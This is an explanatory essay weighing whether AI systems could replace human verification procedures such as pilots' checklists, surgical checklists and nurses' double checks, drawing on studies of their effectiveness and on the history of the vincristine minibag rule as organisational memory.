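# Human error and machine error: can AI systems replace checklists and double checks?

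## What do checklists and double checks do, and what would it mean for AI to replace them?

A verification procedure, such as a checklist, double check or sign-off, is a fixed step that compares work with what it should be before the work takes effect. A pilot reads down a list before takeoff, a second nurse recalculates a dose of chemotherapy, a laboratory supervisor signs a result before it goes out, and a programmer reads a colleague's code before it enters the product. Organisations accept the delay because even skilled people forget steps, misread labels and misjudge situations. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do some of this work and some of this checking, which raises the question of whether the human procedures are still needed. The answer depends first on what the procedures do, and they do more than catch errors.

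### The pilot's checklist

The standard story about checklists starts on 30 October 1935 at Wright Field in Dayton, Ohio, where the US Army Air Corps was testing Boeing's Model 299, a four-engined bomber. The aircraft had a gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still on the ground so that wind cannot damage them. Boeing had recently added it as a safety feature, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Fortress Went Down*. The crew took off with the lock engaged. The nose rose, and the bomber stalled at about 300 feet and crashed. Two of the five men aboard, the pilot, Major Ployer Hill, and Boeing's chief test pilot, Leslie Tower, died of their injuries.

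Hill was an experienced test pilot, though this was his first flight in the type, and Tower, who knew it better than anyone, was right behind him. *Model 299 Crash* (1935), from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, reproduces the investigating board's findings, which explain why their experience didn't help. The lock could hold the elevator (the hinged surface on the tail that points the nose up or down) in several positions. In either of the "down" positions, the aircraft could not have left the ground. In the extreme "up" position, the pilot could not have got into his seat without releasing the controls. The elevator was in the one remaining position, where the ground run felt normal, and the board thought it improbable that any pilot would discover the problem in time.

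The board left three explanations open. Nobody may have tried to unlock the controls, the pilot may have pressed the handle only part of the way, or the mechanism may have failed to release, although there was no evidence that it had ever done so before. In the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*, a survivor from the cockpit, evidently the copilot Donald Putt, supports the first explanation by saying that neither he nor Hill had unlocked anything. A checklist line reading "unlock controls" would address only the first possibility, so to cover all three, the line has to make the pilot move the elevator and see that it moves. Pilots ordinarily made this test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013), but this crew apparently did not.

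According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Air Corps staff then wrote checklists for takeoff, flight, and before and after landing. The magazine also reports that Douglas won the contest and Boeing received a consolation order for 13 aircraft. In *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of Checklists*, a Boeing paper, Higgins and Boorman instead credit Boeing's experts with the lists and say that Boeing won. The underlying idea was older, since in 1911 an Army officer, Benjamin Foulois, had drafted a rule that the pilot and the mechanic should each inspect the aeroplane independently before every flight, with both results going to the senior officer present.

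### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, separated errors in carrying out a plan from errors in the plan itself, and most later work on medical error uses some version of his scheme. In a slip, a person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly. In a lapse, the person forgets a step, as when someone forgets a lock. In a mistake, the person carries out a wrong plan as intended.

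Alanazi, Tully and Lewis (2019), in *Prescribing errors by junior doctors*, give hospital examples of each:

- **Slip:** a doctor is writing out a list of drugs in milligrams for a patient going home, and writes "milligrams" for one drug that should be in micrograms, a thousandfold overdose.
- **Lapse:** a doctor forgets to look at the drug chart for a penicillin allergy before prescribing an antibiotic.
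- **Mistake:** a doctor prescribes the regular dose of enoxaparin, a blood thinner, without taking the patient's kidney function into account.

The third doctor did what he or she meant to do, so the action never felt wrong. Researchers class deliberate rule-breaking separately, as a violation.

Which type of error is most common seems to depend on the job. *Checklists*, a primer from the US government's patient-safety site, AHRQ PSNet, attributes most health-care errors to slips, including lapses. Nurses' accounts of giving drugs fit that pattern. For *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, Keers, Plácido and colleagues (2018) interviewed nursing staff about 26 errors and near misses, of which 16 were slips or lapses and 5 were mistakes. But when Alanazi and colleagues coded 118 failures behind prescribing errors that junior doctors described, 67 were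 mistakes and 38 were slips or lapses. The proportions are rough because both studies cover only errors that volunteers were willing to discuss. Still, a check that works well for giving drugs may work badly for prescribing them.

### What each kind of check can stop

| | Slip | Lapse | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | If an item makes someone look at the result | Yes, its main use | Only one that the list's author foresaw |
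| Independent double check | Usually, unless the same thing misleads both people | If the second person looks for the missing step | Only if the second person judges the plan itself |
| Sign-off | Only if the signer looks | Only if the signer looks | Only if the signer looks and judges the plan |
| Forcing function | Yes, for the action it blocks | Yes, for the action it blocks | Yes, for the action it blocks |

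Checklists are weak against mistakes because a list of steps helps someone who already has the right plan. For diagnostic errors, AHRQ PSNet suggests training, supervision and decision support instead. A checklist can catch the enoxaparin mistake if it includes "kidney function?", but people must first agree on what good practice is.

An independent double check is a second check made without seeing the first checker's answer. *Independent Double Checks*, from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), describes how this should work for chemotherapy. A pharmacist recalculates the dose and prepares the syringe, then a nurse works out the dose again from the order before comparing results. If the first person instead holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?", the check is primed, because the second person now expects to see 5 units. The NHS Specialist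 Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* adds that the first person must still check their own work, even when a second check follows.

A second person rarely repeats the first person's miscalculation, but the same confusing drug label can mislead them both. *What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. It calls it a plausibility review when a nurse uses professional knowledge to see that the prescription itself is wrong. Two nurses can compare a syringe with a prescription perfectly and still pass a dose that should never have been prescribed. The paper also proposes dropping the term "primed check" for comparisons, because nobody can compare two labels without reading them, and reading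 is already a form of priming. It accepts that the term remains useful for calculating and counting, which people can do independently.

A sign-off is a named person's approval of the work. In the hospital that Keers and colleagues studied, two authorised members of staff had to check and sign for every injectable medicine. Any protection came from the checking, because a signature alone doesn't stop errors. ISMP warns that some staff see a double check as simply a second signature or biometric scan that the system requires before they can continue.

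A forcing function is a design that makes the wrong action impossible, so nobody has to notice it. The classic hospital example, given in a slide from ISMP Canada, is removing concentrated potassium chloride, which can kill if injected by accident, from ward stock. *Potassium Chloride Injection Still Poses Threats to Patients* (Grissinger, 2011) reports that virtually all US hospitals have done this on typical patient-care units, and traces the original deaths to gaps in knowledge. Those errors were therefore mistakes, and the measure still prevents them because a nurse who doesn't know the danger can't inject a vial that isn't on the ward. The Model 299's gust lock had an accidental forcing function, since one of its positions would have kept the pilot out of his seat. Many later gust locks deliberately block the throttle or the engine start. The weakness of forcing functions is that each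 one blocks only the action its designer thought of.

### Five jobs in one pause

A checklist or double check may at once prompt memory, detect errors, make a team talk, give someone authority to stop the work, and record who is accountable for it. The pause before a surgical incision does all five. People who propose to automate a check are usually thinking of its role in stopping errors.

Under the World Health Organization's checklist for operating theatres (WHO, 2009), the team confirms before the first incision that everyone has given their name and role. They also confirm the patient's name, the procedure and the incision site, and answer a question about preventive antibiotics. The antibiotics question is mostly a reminder. Confirming the name, procedure and site is meant to catch errors. If the consent form lists the left knee but the drapes are open over the right one, this is the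 last chance to notice before the surgeon cuts.

The introductions are meant to get people talking who may never have worked together, and they don't involve comparing one thing with another. AHRQ's *Does Our Checklist Meet the Goals*, a guide for hospitals that adapt the WHO list, calls for every item to be read aloud for a similar purpose, so that the whole team hears it.

Telling a nurse about a problem does little good if the nurse cannot act on it, and Pfeiffer and colleagues note that a checker may not dare to raise an error with someone senior. A formal pause puts anyone who skips it in the wrong, whatever their rank. *Integrating patient safety education into early medical education* includes a quiz question for medical students in which a surgeon rushes the team into starting although the charge nurse wants a time-out. The correct answer is that the surgeon has committed a violation.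 Finally, checklists create a record. Under Alberta Health Services' *Safe Surgery Checklist User Manual*, a checklist is complete only when the team has finished all three sections and documented them in the patient's health record.

Software could detect errors by comparing the patient's wristband and the site marking with the operating list, and it could show a reminder about antibiotics. It could also log its comparisons, though that is different from recording who took responsibility. Conversation and the standing to object exist between the people in the room.

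### Kinds of machine checker

Machines already do a good deal of checking. A rule-based checker is software or a set of sensors that tests conditions someone wrote down in advance. A barcode scanner at the bedside compares the drug in the nurse's hand with the order, allergy software compares a new prescription with the patient's listed allergies, and some cockpits have electronic checklists that sense the state of the aircraft's systems. Sensing helps when a crew member answers that an item is set when it isn't, which is one of four human failures that Higgins and Boorman list. ISMP considers barcode scanning more reliable than a second person for confirming the right drug, dose and patient, but suggests that a second person may be better for catching a wrongly programmed infusion pump or a mixed-up line.

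A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data. One trained on thousands of labelled X-rays, for example, can mark likely fractures. Nobody wrote down its conditions, so a reviewer can't read through them to see what it will miss. A language model is a learned model that is trained largely on text and produces text in reply. It could read a prescription alongside the patient's notes and comment on whether the dose makes sense. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. It might look up the latest kidney results, recalculate the dose and change the order.

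A barcode scanner makes comparisons, but a language model can attempt something closer to a plausibility review, which is the part of checking that fixed rules handle worst. This is why people are again asking whether AI could replace the procedures that barcode scanning did not.

### Three meanings of "replace"

"AI can replace the double check" can mean three things. Take a dose of chemotherapy.

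1. The AI does the task, so people drop the check. Software works out the dose and nobody recalculates it.
2. The AI does the check. A pharmacist works out the dose as before, and software takes the place of the second person.
3. The AI writes or maintains the procedure. People still work out the dose and check it, while a language model drafts their checklist and revises it when the guidelines change.

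Evidence for one of these is easy to mistake for evidence for another. If an AI is to do the task unchecked, it should be compared with human work *after* checking. Suppose, for illustration, that a pharmacist gets 1 dose in 100 wrong and a second person catches nine out of ten of those errors, so that 1 wrong dose in 1,000 reaches a patient. A machine that gets 1 dose in 200 wrong is twice as accurate as the pharmacist, but used alone it would let through five times as many errors as the pharmacist and the checker together. A study that compared the machine with unaided pharmacists would show that the machine was more accurate, but not that the check could be dropped.

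The relevant measures of an AI checker are its sensitivity, the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity, the share of correct items it leaves alone. Neither can be inferred from its accuracy at working out doses. Pfeiffer and colleagues treat producing a figure, comparing two figures and judging whether a figure is sensible as separate activities that need separate arrangements, and a system may be good at one and poor at another. Success as a checker also doesn't justify letting the AI take over the task, because a catch rate depends on the mix of errors, and a checker tested on pharmacists' errors has been tested only on human ones. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that people err mostly at the edges of their knowledge and when tired, while language models err at seemingly random points and with undiminished confidence.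 Their description dates from January 2025 and may fit newer models less well, but any change in who does the task can change the errors the checker has to catch.

People whose work is checked also adapt to whoever checks it. In the interviews that Alanazi and colleagues analysed, one junior doctor admitted to leaving the duration off antibiotic prescriptions when he could not find it out, because "I know pharmacy will ring back". The pharmacist who rings back is supplying missing information as well as checking. Software that only matched the box to the prescription would have no duration to match, and a trial that counted mismatched boxes would not show that this part of the pharmacist's work had been lost.

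An AI that writes the procedure needs to be tested on whether it puts the right items on the checklist. ISMP describes a cancer service that reviews its own checks and finds that the prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all calculate or confirm the patient's body surface area, which is used to calculate the dose, but nobody verifies that the drug is due in this cycle and on this day. A system could calculate surface area perfectly, or catch every error in other people's calculations, without closing that gap. Finding it requires knowing how the whole service works and why each step is there. A missing item can also affect more people than a single wrong dose, because it applies to every patient treated under the checklist until somebody notices.

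## How well do human checks work?

An AI that takes over a task, a check or the writing of a checklist should do at least as well as the human procedure it replaces. Researchers studying these procedures in operating theatres, on children's wards and in airline cockpits have found large gaps between the rules and what people do, and mixed evidence that the checks prevent harm.

### The surgical checklist

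*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the WHO checklist in eight hospitals, in places as different as Seattle, New Delhi and rural Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients having non-cardiac surgery before introducing the 19-item list and 3,955 afterwards, and found that the death rate roughly halved.

Hospitals around the world then adopted the checklist quickly. Ontario's health ministry made hospitals publish how often they used one, and *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) treated the rollout as a natural experiment. It compared two three-month periods at 101 hospitals, one ending three months before each hospital introduced the checklist and the other starting three months after. Deaths fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

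| | Eight hospitals, 2007–08 | Ontario, 2008–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Evidence that teams did the steps | All six tracked safety steps done for 34.2% of patients, then 56.7% | Hospitals' own reports, nearly all 99% or 100% |

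These results conflict less than they seem to. In Ontario, the odds ratio for death was 0.91 (below 1 means deaths became rarer), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03. A halving of deaths is therefore unlikely, but the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a slight rise. If the measured fall was real, it amounts to roughly 60 fewer deaths in three months.

Ontario's patients also had a lower risk of dying to begin with. About 60% of the operations were day cases, and a fifth were eye operations. Even in the 2009 study, the fall in deaths at the four hospitals in high-income countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not significant. At the other four, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. But low starting risk can't be the whole explanation. Among Ontario's emergency patients, who were far more likely to die, deaths fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, about the same proportion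 as for everyone else and again not significant.

Both studies compare results before and after the checklist was introduced, so neither can separate its effect from that of anything else that changed at the time. This is a bigger problem for the 2009 study, because more changed at once. The researchers told each hospital where it was falling short and required a local leader and the support of management, and three hospitals changed where staff gave antibiotics. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist appears to have reduced infections there by getting a known treatment to more patients. But at another hospital, teams did all six tracked steps for 94% of patients both before and after, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team introductions and briefings,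 which nobody could measure, may have caused that drop, or the cause may have been something other than the checklist.

The other big unknown is how faithfully teams used the checklist. The Ontario hospitals reported their own compliance, and the figures date from 2013, well after the periods that Urbach and colleagues compared. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* describes an editorial on the study in which the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures. The 2009 study gives some reason to share his doubt. Its hospitals had volunteered, and each had a full-time data collector, yet more than four in ten patients missed at least one of the six steps after the checklist was introduced.

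In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (BMJ, 2019), Haynes and his co-author Atul Gawande debated Urbach and another surgeon, Justin Dimick. Haynes and Gawande blamed the rollout, arguing that a checklist imposed without support produces paperwork. They noted that deaths after inpatient surgery in Scotland fell by 39% during a well-supported national programme, with no such fall among patients who did not have surgery. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary training programme, but not at other hospitals in the state. Urbach and Dimick replied that hospitals that finish such a programme differ in many ways from those that don't. Haynes and Gawande largely conceded this, but answered that even motivated teams need a tool.

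There is also some reason to doubt the lack-of-support explanation in Ontario itself, because 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had used a special intervention or educational programme, although it isn't clear how thorough these were. When the debate appeared, the only published randomised trial covered two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths, and critics objected that it had left out patients whose teams didn't comply.

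Newer reviews haven't settled the matter. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, a 2026 narrative review, still reports that checklists are associated with fewer complications and deaths, an association both sides already accepted. Most plausibly, a checklist helps a team that uses it seriously, especially where basic steps were often missing, but requiring teams to use one does very little to guarantee that benefit.

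### Nurses' double checks

The best direct evidence on double checks comes from *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), a study at an Australian children's hospital. Observers watched 298 nurses on nine wards give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and recorded how each double check was done. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

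Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses nearly always made one, but the check was independent for only 36 doses (1.0%). It was primed for 3,296 (92.5%) and incomplete or missing for 231 (6.5%). Where policy required a double check, making one was not significantly associated with errors (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.65 to 1.21) or with their potential severity. The average check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

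Primed checks may still have an effect. Few doses went without a full check, so the comparison is imprecise, and the interval includes both a reduction of about a third and an increase. Nurses also made too few independent checks for the study to test whether such checks work.

For the other 1,577 doses a double check was optional, and nurses chose to make one for 416 of them. Errors were less likely in the doses they double-checked (odds ratio 0.71) and potentially less severe. Checks may work when people choose to make them, since a nurse who asks for help because a dose looks odd has a reason to listen to the answer.

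But nurses didn't choose at random when to make optional checks. In the same data, *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that nurses made more of them when they weren't multitasking, for example. A nurse who is doing one thing at a time probably makes fewer errors with or without a colleague, which would exaggerate the benefit of checking. Nurses also asked for more checks when they had less than two years' experience or were giving drugs by routes other than the mouth. One would expect more errors in both cases, which would hide some of the benefit. The researchers used regression to adjust for differences between doses, but they could adjust only for what had been recorded, which didn't include how careful a nurse was being.

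Zhao and colleagues describe a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues that found only three good-quality studies of double checking. One linked it to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses complied. The review also found that most studies didn't distinguish independent checks from primed ones, and that none compared error rates between the two. Zhao and colleagues do cite the review for the finding that independent checks detect more dosing errors. But no one has yet measured whether this leads to fewer wrong doses on a working ward, so the case for independent checks rests more on reasoning than on outcome data.

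Zhao and colleagues' review covers 14 studies of why nurses follow double-checking rules and what makes them do so more often. The usual obstacles are interruptions, heavy workloads and having no colleague free, and some junior nurses are reluctant to question a senior one. Nurses also follow some steps of a check more often than others. In a British children's hospital, they completed 11 of 15 steps more than 90% of the time, but independently calculated the dose in only about 30% of cases, even though a second person who starts afresh can help most at that step.

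### Checklists and monitoring in the cockpit

Airlines have used checklists for longer than hospitals, and pilots train in them intensively. For the NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from the cockpit's spare seat. He recorded every departure from the written procedures that he could see, however small, and counted 899, or about 15 per flight.

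Of these, 194 involved checklists. Pilots at these airlines normally set the controls in a memorised sequence and then read a checklist to confirm the most important ones, so that those items are covered twice. In 48 cases, the most common kind, they skipped the memorised sequence and used the checklist as instructions, so the important items were covered only once and items not on the list could be missed. In another 43 cases, a pilot answered a checklist item without looking, answered before looking, or said it was correctly set when it wasn't. One captain replied "On" for an air supply that was off. Pilots also left out or garbled items (42 cases), ran lists at bad moments (31), recited them from memory (17) or failed to call for them at all (13).

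Pilots made 391 deviations in monitoring, which means keeping watch on the aircraft and on the other pilot. In 211 of them, a pilot made a required callout late or not at all, most often "1,000 feet to go" before levelling off. Pilots skipped a required verification 113 times and failed to keep track of the aircraft's state or position 67 times. The remaining 314 deviations were in flying and operating the aircraft, the tasks that checklists and monitoring are meant to protect.

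Fifteen deviations per flight is a small share of the opportunities for error. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 items, and pilots could get each of them wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman put the deviation rate at probably well under 1% per opportunity. An older estimate for nuclear power plants is of the same order of magnitude. According to Veillette's *Give E-Checklists an A+* (2012), a handbook by the reliability researcher Alan Swain puts the chance of error at 1 in 100 per item on a list without boxes to tick, and 3 in 1,000 on a list with them.

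People were much worse at catching deviations than at avoiding them. Someone corrected 35% of the deviations in flying and operating the aircraft, 14% of those in checklist use, 6% of those in monitoring, and 18% overall. In this study, the 35% comes closest to measuring the share of errors that the crew's checking detects, but it's rough because it includes errors caught by outsiders such as air traffic controllers and leaves out anything a pilot noticed and let pass. The overall figure also depends on what the observer counts. Dismukes and Berman cite an audit of airline flights in which crews caught 36% of errors and a simulator study in which crews caught 63%. They suggest that their own figure is lower partly because they recorded trivial deviations.

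Rank seems to matter too. Captains corrected 27.9% of the deviations first officers made while flying, but first officers pointed out only 12.1% of those captains made while flying. The data can't show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet more often.

In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations had no discernible result beyond weakening a safeguard, often because another safeguard still worked. For example, when a pilot forgot to call "1,000 feet to go", the autopilot levelled the aircraft anyway. But 8.5% of deviations put the aircraft into a state that the crew had to correct, such as a wrong speed or a badly set system.

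An error occasionally gets past every check. Before a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus in 2005, maintenance staff had apparently left the cabin pressurisation on manual. The pilots missed the setting during their preflight procedures, on the checklist before starting the engines, and on the checklist after takeoff. They lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people on board died.

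### The check as written and the check as done

In all three settings, the written procedure was a poor guide to the checks people actually did. The Helios crew's procedures gave them three chances to notice that one switch was in the wrong position, and they missed it each time. The Australian hospital required independent double checks, but its staff did only 36.

Compliance records are weak evidence that nurses do double checks properly, because they tend to measure what is written down. Zhao and colleagues review two programmes where this matters. In an American rehabilitation unit, documented double checks of insulin rose from 35% to 72% after the unit introduced stickers for the second nurse to sign. That figure counts signatures, so it doesn't show whether nurses checked more doses. In a Malaysian neonatal unit, managers retrained the nurses and issued a standard procedure. An audit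 of the written procedure would have recorded an improvement, but researchers who then watched covertly found that the share of drug calculations checked by a second nurse had fallen from 79.3% to 4.7%, mainly because nurses couldn't find a free colleague or didn't want to interrupt one.

Carelessness does not explain every skipped check. Zhao and colleagues suggest that skipping checks can be a reasonable adaptation when time is short, and some nurses say they decide case by case which doses are risky enough to need a colleague's check. Dismukes and Berman avoid the word "error" because some deviations may have been the right thing to do.

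### What a machine should be compared with

The fair comparison for a machine is with the check as staff actually do it, because that is the protection people would lose. Software might look inadequate beside an ideal independent double check and still be better than the primed check that nurses make in practice. The software should likewise be judged as staff use it, rather than by its catch rate on a tidy set of test cases. Zhao and colleagues warn that staff invent workarounds when a system is slow or confusing.

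Human and machine checkers should also be tested on the same errors, counted in the same way. Cockpit catch rates of 18%, 36% and 63% came from studies with different methods, so comparing a machine's score from one study with a human score from another means very little. Tests should also count the mistakes a checker makes per item, as well as the errors it catches. Software that mishandled one item in a hundred would make about two mistakes per flight on a set of 197 items, which is not much better than crews who averaged 3.2 checklist deviations per flight.

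A hospital considering new software should compare it with an improved human double check as well as the neglected one it has now. Otherwise, it could buy something it doesn't need. Zhao and colleagues describe an American children's hospital that raised two-person verification of infusion pumps from 0% to 90% by building it into the pause before a procedure and giving staff constant feedback. The second person caught four programming errors before they reached a patient, with almost no delays.

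A check that catches few errors may still be worth keeping for its other benefits. Urbach and Dimick doubt that the surgical checklist saves as many lives as its supporters claim, but in the BMJ debate they strongly encourage hospitals to keep using it because it improves teamwork and gives nurses a larger role. Haynes and Gawande think it saves lives through these changes. In South Carolina, the hospitals whose staff reported the biggest improvements in teamwork also had the biggest falls in deaths, although that too is only an association. Double checks may have a similar benefit that none of these studies measured. Newer nurses ask for more optional double checks, and some of them are probably asking a colleague to show them how to give the drug.

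## What knowledge do procedures hold, and is it lost when they go?

Even a check that rarely catches anything may preserve a lesson from something that went wrong. Such lessons are part of organisational memory, which is what an organisation has learned and keeps in its rules, records, tools and habits after the people who learned it have left. If AI replaces a procedure, some of this memory could be lost, and people might not notice until an old accident happened again.

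### How organisations remember

Levitt and March (1988) argue in *Organizational Learning* that organisations learn by turning conclusions about past events into routines, which include rules, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs. Routines survive when staff leave, and they carry forward "the lessons, but not the history". A new nurse might learn that vincristine, a cancer drug, comes in a small infusion bag and never in a syringe. She could follow that rule for her whole career without hearing about the patients who died before it existed.

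This kind of memory leaves out much of an organisation's experience because recording it costs too much. Lessons can also disappear when many newcomers arrive at once, or when newcomers already follow the norms of a profession. Even a well-recorded lesson may not come to mind when someone needs it, because people most easily recall the routines they have used often or recently. Rules about rare dangers are therefore especially easy to forget.

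Written procedures are only one place where an organisation keeps its memory. *Organizational Memory* (Walsh and Ungson, 1991) lists five places inside an organisation: individuals, the culture, established ways of doing the work, the structure of roles, and the physical layout of the workplace. Outside archives are a sixth. For vincristine, these might be, in the same order, a pharmacist who remembers a death, a ward's habit of being wary of the drug, the steps for preparing the bag, a rule about who may give spinal injections, a separate room for spinal drugs, and the report of a public inquiry. A language model trained on the inquiry's report could still have no information about the ward.

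The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued in *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) that organisations have no memory, because only people remember, and they leave. One remedy he proposed was to attach to every instruction a note giving the reason for it, with accounts of the accidents it would have prevented.

People who defend old rules often cite a parable from G. K. Chesterton's *The Thing* (1929). A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it, and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to find out what it is for, and says he may then be allowed to destroy it.

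### How vincristine ended up in a bag

Doctors inject vincristine into a vein to treat leukaemia and other cancers. If someone injects it into the fluid around the spinal cord instead (the intrathecal route), it nearly always kills the patient. The same patients often need other drugs by that route, so a syringe of vincristine can end up beside one meant for the spine.

*Inadvertent intrathecal vincristine administration causes fatalities* dates the first reported case of vincristine being mistakenly injected into the spinal fluid to 1968, and counts 17 published cases in the US and another 49 worldwide up to 2007. In *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors*, Noble and Donaldson call the problem a classic systems error that had gone unsolved for nearly 40 years, and name failure to learn from history as one cause.

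Britain had earlier cases to learn from when, on 4 January 2001, doctors at Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham injected vincristine into the spine of Wayne Jowett, an 18-year-old who died the following month. The coroner at his inquest heard that similar errors had killed or paralysed 14 patients in the previous 15 years, as Dyer (2001) reported in *Government to introduce safer administration of cancer drugs after fatal error*. According to the commentary *Not again*, England's chief medical officer had singled out this error for elimination less than a year before, in his report *An Organisation with a Memory*.

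The danger was therefore well known nationally, but much less so on the ward. According to The Independent's *Scandal of an NHS that makes 1m errors a year*, an inquiry criticised the doctors for not making proper checks, and found complacency about safety and little awareness of how dangerous the drug was. The inquiry's report, Toft (2001), *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre*, attributed the death to a failure of the whole system. Patient Safety Learning lists its main recommendations, including separate prescription charts for spinal drugs, better training, stronger checks that involved the patient and family, and a new spinal needle that would not connect to a syringe meant for a vein.

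Some hospitals had already tried diluting vincristine in a bigger syringe, thinking nobody would inject so much fluid into a spine. But NSW Health's *Safety Alert 04/06* (2006) warned that people had done so with both 10 mL and 20 mL syringes, and *Preventing intrathecal administration of vincristine* reports deaths with both sizes. It concludes that the safest course is to stop using syringes for the drug.

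WHO recommended the same, with small infusion bags (minibags) wherever possible. In 2008, England's National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals to use 50 mL minibags because, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Fatalities prompt new guidance on chemotherapy drug*, incidents were still occurring outside the UK.

The bag is a forcing function, since it holds too much fluid for a spinal injection and is hard to attach to a spinal needle. The Joint Commission (2023), which accredits US hospitals, reports that these accidents have become less common in the US and that the remaining ones typically involve syringes. Nobody has run a controlled trial, because it would be unethical. But the bag physically hinders the mistake, which makes the case for it much stronger than a fall in reported deaths alone would.

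Some hospitals have done what Kletz wanted and kept the reason with the rule. The policy in Ballarat Health Services' *Chemotherapy* opens by explaining that spinal vincristine has killed the patient in 85% of cases and permanently disabled the rest. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service also explains the danger beside the requirements, although the 2008 guidance is now archived.

Other details are easier to lose. Labels should read "For intravenous use only – fatal if given by other routes", and *Preventing intrathecal administration of vincristine* forbids "Not for intrathecal use". Someone editing the label might think the two were interchangeable. The ban is probably there because a person in a hurry can miss the word "not" and read the rest as an instruction.

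### Why outcome data may not show what the rule is worth

A hospital could train a model on its own records to recommend how to prepare each drug, and score the recommendations on recorded harm, staff time and cost. The records would include the price of minibags, any extra minutes spent preparing them, and any case in which the drug leaked from a vein and damaged the tissue. Critics feared that minibags would make such leaks more common, though *Preventing intrathecal administration of vincristine* says nobody had reported this as a problem. The records would not, however, show the benefit of minibags, because they don't include deaths that were prevented.

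If every record dates from after the hospital switched to bags, it has no syringe cases to compare them with, and collecting more records under the same rule won't help. If the records include older syringe cases, the difficulty is that the accident is so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that it strikes once in 100,000 cases when there is no rule, and that each case carries the same independent risk. The chance that 20,000 records contain no accident is

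(1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82.

So about four in five hospitals with that many records would have a clean history without the rule. If the rule prevents nine accidents in ten, the risk falls to one in a million, and clean histories become more common still:

| Records | Chance of no accident without the rule | Chance of no accident with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 82% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 90% |
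| 300,000 | 5% | 74% |

Twenty thousand cases without an accident are weak evidence of safety. At 95% confidence, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700, which is 15 times the risk assumed here. Even with a million cases prepared each way, the hospital should expect only about ten accidents with syringes and one with bags. A model trained to predict common outcomes could easily treat those few deaths as noise.

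Pooling records from many hospitals would help, if the records included how each dose was prepared. England's 2008 rule responded to accidents in other countries, so a model trained only on English records from the years just before it might not have detected a need for the rule.

People who learn only from their own results have the same problem, which Levitt and March call the paucity of experience. But people usually learn about rare accidents by investigating how they happened, rather than by calculating rates. After Jowett's death, investigators worked out how the syringe had reached his spine and what could have stopped it. One well-understood death can justify a rule before there have been enough deaths for a model that looks for correlations to find the pattern.

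Near misses can fill some of the gap. If staff caught and reported 100 near misses for every accident, 20,000 syringe cases would contain about 20 near misses, enough for a model to detect. Levitt and March similarly describe organisations that supplement real history with accounts of what might have happened, although this adds some guesswork. However, a good forcing function also removes the near misses, because nurses have nothing to catch once no syringe of vincristine reaches the ward.

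### What changes when a model has the reason

AI can still learn the vincristine rule. The medical text used to train a language model probably includes the warnings many times, and a hospital can also give the model the policy. Like a new nurse, the model can then learn the rule without needing to find deaths in the hospital's data.

The reason for a rule shows where else the rule should apply. "Never put vincristine in a syringe" covers one drug, but the reason for it, that vincristine kills if it enters the spine and a syringe can be attached to a spinal needle, supports the same precaution for any drug with the same danger. The NHS requirements also cover the related drugs vinblastine, vindesine and vinorelbine. The reason also shows when a substitute would do. If a pharmacy ran out of 50 mL bags, a person or model that had only the rule would not know what to use instead, while one that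 had the reason could work out that a different bag might be safe and a 20 mL syringe would not.

A model trained on outcomes and a language model supplied with written reasons are therefore different replacements for a procedure, even if both are sold as AI. A hospital could combine them by letting the outcome-trained model suggest changes and requiring the language model, or a pharmacist, to look for a documented reason against each one. This would still miss any reason that nobody wrote down. It would also depend on the language model bringing up the right rule at the right moment, which is a different skill from reciting it when asked.

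### When the reason no longer holds

Organisations also remember things that aren't worth remembering. Levitt and March describe competency traps, in which an organisation gets so good at an inferior procedure that it never gains enough experience with a better one to make switching worthwhile. They also describe superstitious learning, in which people draw confident lessons from results that their actions did not cause. An organisation that nearly always succeeds will credit its success to whatever routines it happened to follow.

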